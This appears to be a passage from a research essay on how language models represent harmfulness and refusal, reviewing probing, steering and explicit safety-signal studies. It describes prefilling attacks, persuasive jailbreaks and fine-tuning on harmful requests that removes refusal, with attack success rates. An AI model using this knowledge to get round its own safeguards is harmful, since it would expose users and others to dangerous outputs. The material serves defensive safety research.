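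*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct accept, and harmless prompts that they refuse. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states for accepted harmful prompts resembled those for other harmful prompts. A few tokens later, at the end of the assistant header, they resembled those for accepted harmless prompts instead. Refused harmless prompts showed the opposite pattern. The hidden states therefore seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the end of the instruction and mainly the decision to refuse at the end of the header.

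To test whether the models use this information, Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction at each of the two positions and steered the models with them. Both directions could make a model refuse harmless instructions. Zhao and colleagues then added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", though "No" is itself a kind of refusal. The harmfulness direction thus affects the model's judgment of harm, while the refusal direction mainly affects how it replies.

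Fine-tuning can also change whether a model refuses without changing whether it recognizes harm. Zhao and colleagues trained the models to comply with between 50 and 400 harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores at the end of the instruction hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect late in responses. Fifty steps of training on harmless instructions reduced a recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. After 1,000 such steps, the header probe still caught more than 99%.

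However, models sometimes seem to comply because they have not recognized the harm. When Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score as a classifier, it flagged 93.9% of the harmful instructions that Llama-2 had accepted, but only 59.3% of those accepted by Llama-3 and 54.6% of those accepted by Qwen2. For successful jailbreaks that rephrased a request persuasively, the rates were 41.6% for Llama-2, 65.0% for Llama-3 and 75.0% for Qwen2. Some of the misses may come from the cutoff, which Zhao and colleagues set at zero without tuning it, rather than from a failure to recognize harm.

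These measurements all come from the prompt, before the response begins. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal probe through the written reasoning of reasoning models. In models with poor safety scores, the probe's reading stayed about as high as in well-aligned models for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few formatting tokens before the answer. Those models had kept an internal tendency to refuse through most of their reasoning and lost it just before it could affect the reply.

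A single link $w$ also oversimplifies refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including those made on safety grounds and those of tasks a model can't do, and found distinct directions for them. However, steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off, in which refusing more harmful requests meant also refusing more harmless ones.

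### An explicit safety signal

If models recognize harm but don't act on it, developers could train the connection directly. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that ordinary alignment leaves the model to learn a safe-or-unsafe decision implicitly. In their view, other goals of the same training, such as tone and phrasing, dilute that signal. They therefore add a special token whose only task is to classify the text as benign or malicious, and train it together with the usual objective:

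$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{cls}}$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss, and $\lambda$ is small (0.1 or 0.01) so that it doesn't dominate training.

The model checks this token repeatedly as it generates a response. If the prompt looked benign, the token attends only to the 10 most recent tokens, so a harmless beginning can't hide a harmful turn. The signal affects the response directly because response tokens can attend to the special token. In addition, if the token's classification changes to malicious and stays that way for a few steps, the software inserts the opening of a refusal and lets the model continue. Checking often at first and less often later adds less than 20% overhead to generation.

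The table gives the success rate of prefilling attacks on HEx-PHI for different versions of Llama-2-7B.

| Training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| SFT on the same data | 92.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 21.5% |
| Meta's chat model, trained with RLHF | 60.9% |
| Explicit safety signal | 1.2% |

Li and Kim also compared their model with published results for a model trained on recovery data. After 40 harmful tokens, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against their model and 4.5% of the time against the other.

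The SFT model was trained on the same refusals and still failed to refuse after more than nine in ten harmful openings. So a model can refuse late in a response even if its training data contain no late refusals, provided something detects the harm and starts the refusal. Once the software has inserted the first words of the refusal, the model can easily complete it, as even a base model can.

This doesn't prove that the original model already recognized harm in its own responses, because the classification loss may have taught it to. Li and Kim also trained the classifier during an extra round of pretraining, although leaving that out made attacks only slightly more successful. A cleaner test would freeze the network and train only the classifier on its hidden states.

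In another experiment, they turned off the inserted refusals, asked a harmless question about cooking and forced harmful text into the answer at the tenth token. Letting the response attend to the special token changed how the model continued, and giving that token more weight strengthened the effect. Because the question was harmless, the signal must have come from the response. Prefilling tests with harmful prompts can't show this, since the signal could come from the prompt.

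### Objections

A probe may pick up something other than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize harmful prompts and reached more than 98% accuracy on prompts from the datasets used for training. The probes did far worse on other datasets. The accuracy of one probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on AdvBench. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

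Zhang and colleagues' probe seems less dependent on wording, since it flagged only 0.4% of XSTest prompts for Gemma-2-9B-it, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%. The same controls would still be useful, particularly a word-counting classifier trained on the same responses.

Even if a probe does detect harmfulness, the model may never use that information. In the formula above, a probe could read $a$ perfectly even if $w$ were zero. Steering experiments address this objection by changing the hidden state and measuring the effect, but Zhao and colleagues' experiments cover only prompts.

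The inserted header raises a different problem because it may restart the situation in which the model learned to refuse. In safety training, refusals come directly after a header, and Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that aligned models rely heavily on this region. Replacing hidden states from a harmful request with states from a harmless one made the model much more likely to comply when the replaced states came from the header than when they came from the instruction. A refusal after an inserted header therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to refuse in the middle of a response, since the header may have moved it to a context where $w$ was already large.

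This fits the data-coverage hypothesis of Qi and colleagues, which can explain why the model doesn't act on what it knows. Ordinary training never connects that knowledge to a refusal without a header in between. The result fits position decay only if the position count restarts at each header, since otherwise a refusal 2,500 tokens into the response should be very weak. The harmful prompt also stays in the context, so the model might be refusing because of the prompt rather than its own response. Inserting the header after harmful answers to harmless prompts would separate these possibilities.

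Leong and colleagues provide some evidence that the header isn't essential. They found that probes trained on header tokens could also detect harm at ordinary response tokens. Using these probes to decide when to steer the model made attacks much less successful, even without starting a new turn.

### What "incomplete" can mean

A model can have complete knowledge but incompletely trained outputs. The model with $w = 2$ recognizes every harmful text, but its next-token probabilities are far from their target if it should refuse 98% of the time. On a recovery example, the gradient of the log-loss with respect to $w$ has size $a(1-P)$, or 0.98, whereas ordinary refusals provide no such gradient. Unexpressed knowledge can therefore be a form of incomplete learning rather than a competing explanation, as long as "incomplete" refers to outputs.

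Representations are incomplete when a model's hidden states don't distinguish contexts that call for different responses. This may be true of the persuasive prompts that Zhao and colleagues' classifier missed. In such cases, strengthening the link between $a$ and refusal wouldn't help, because $a$ itself is wrong. The model would need training on a wider range of disguised harmful requests. For openly harmful text, which most prefilling tests use, the probes and the models' own answers suggest that the tested models' representations are largely complete.

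Bach and colleagues' measurements don't distinguish these cases. KL profiles and base-favored tokens compare output probabilities, which would look the same whether the problem was in $a$ or $w$. Researchers could separate the two by saving copies of a model throughout safety training, starting with the base model. In each copy, they would measure how well a probe detects harm at each position and how much steering along the harmfulness direction there changes the probability of a refusal. If the probe already worked on the base model and only the effect of steering grew, safety training would have taught the model to act on what it already recognized.
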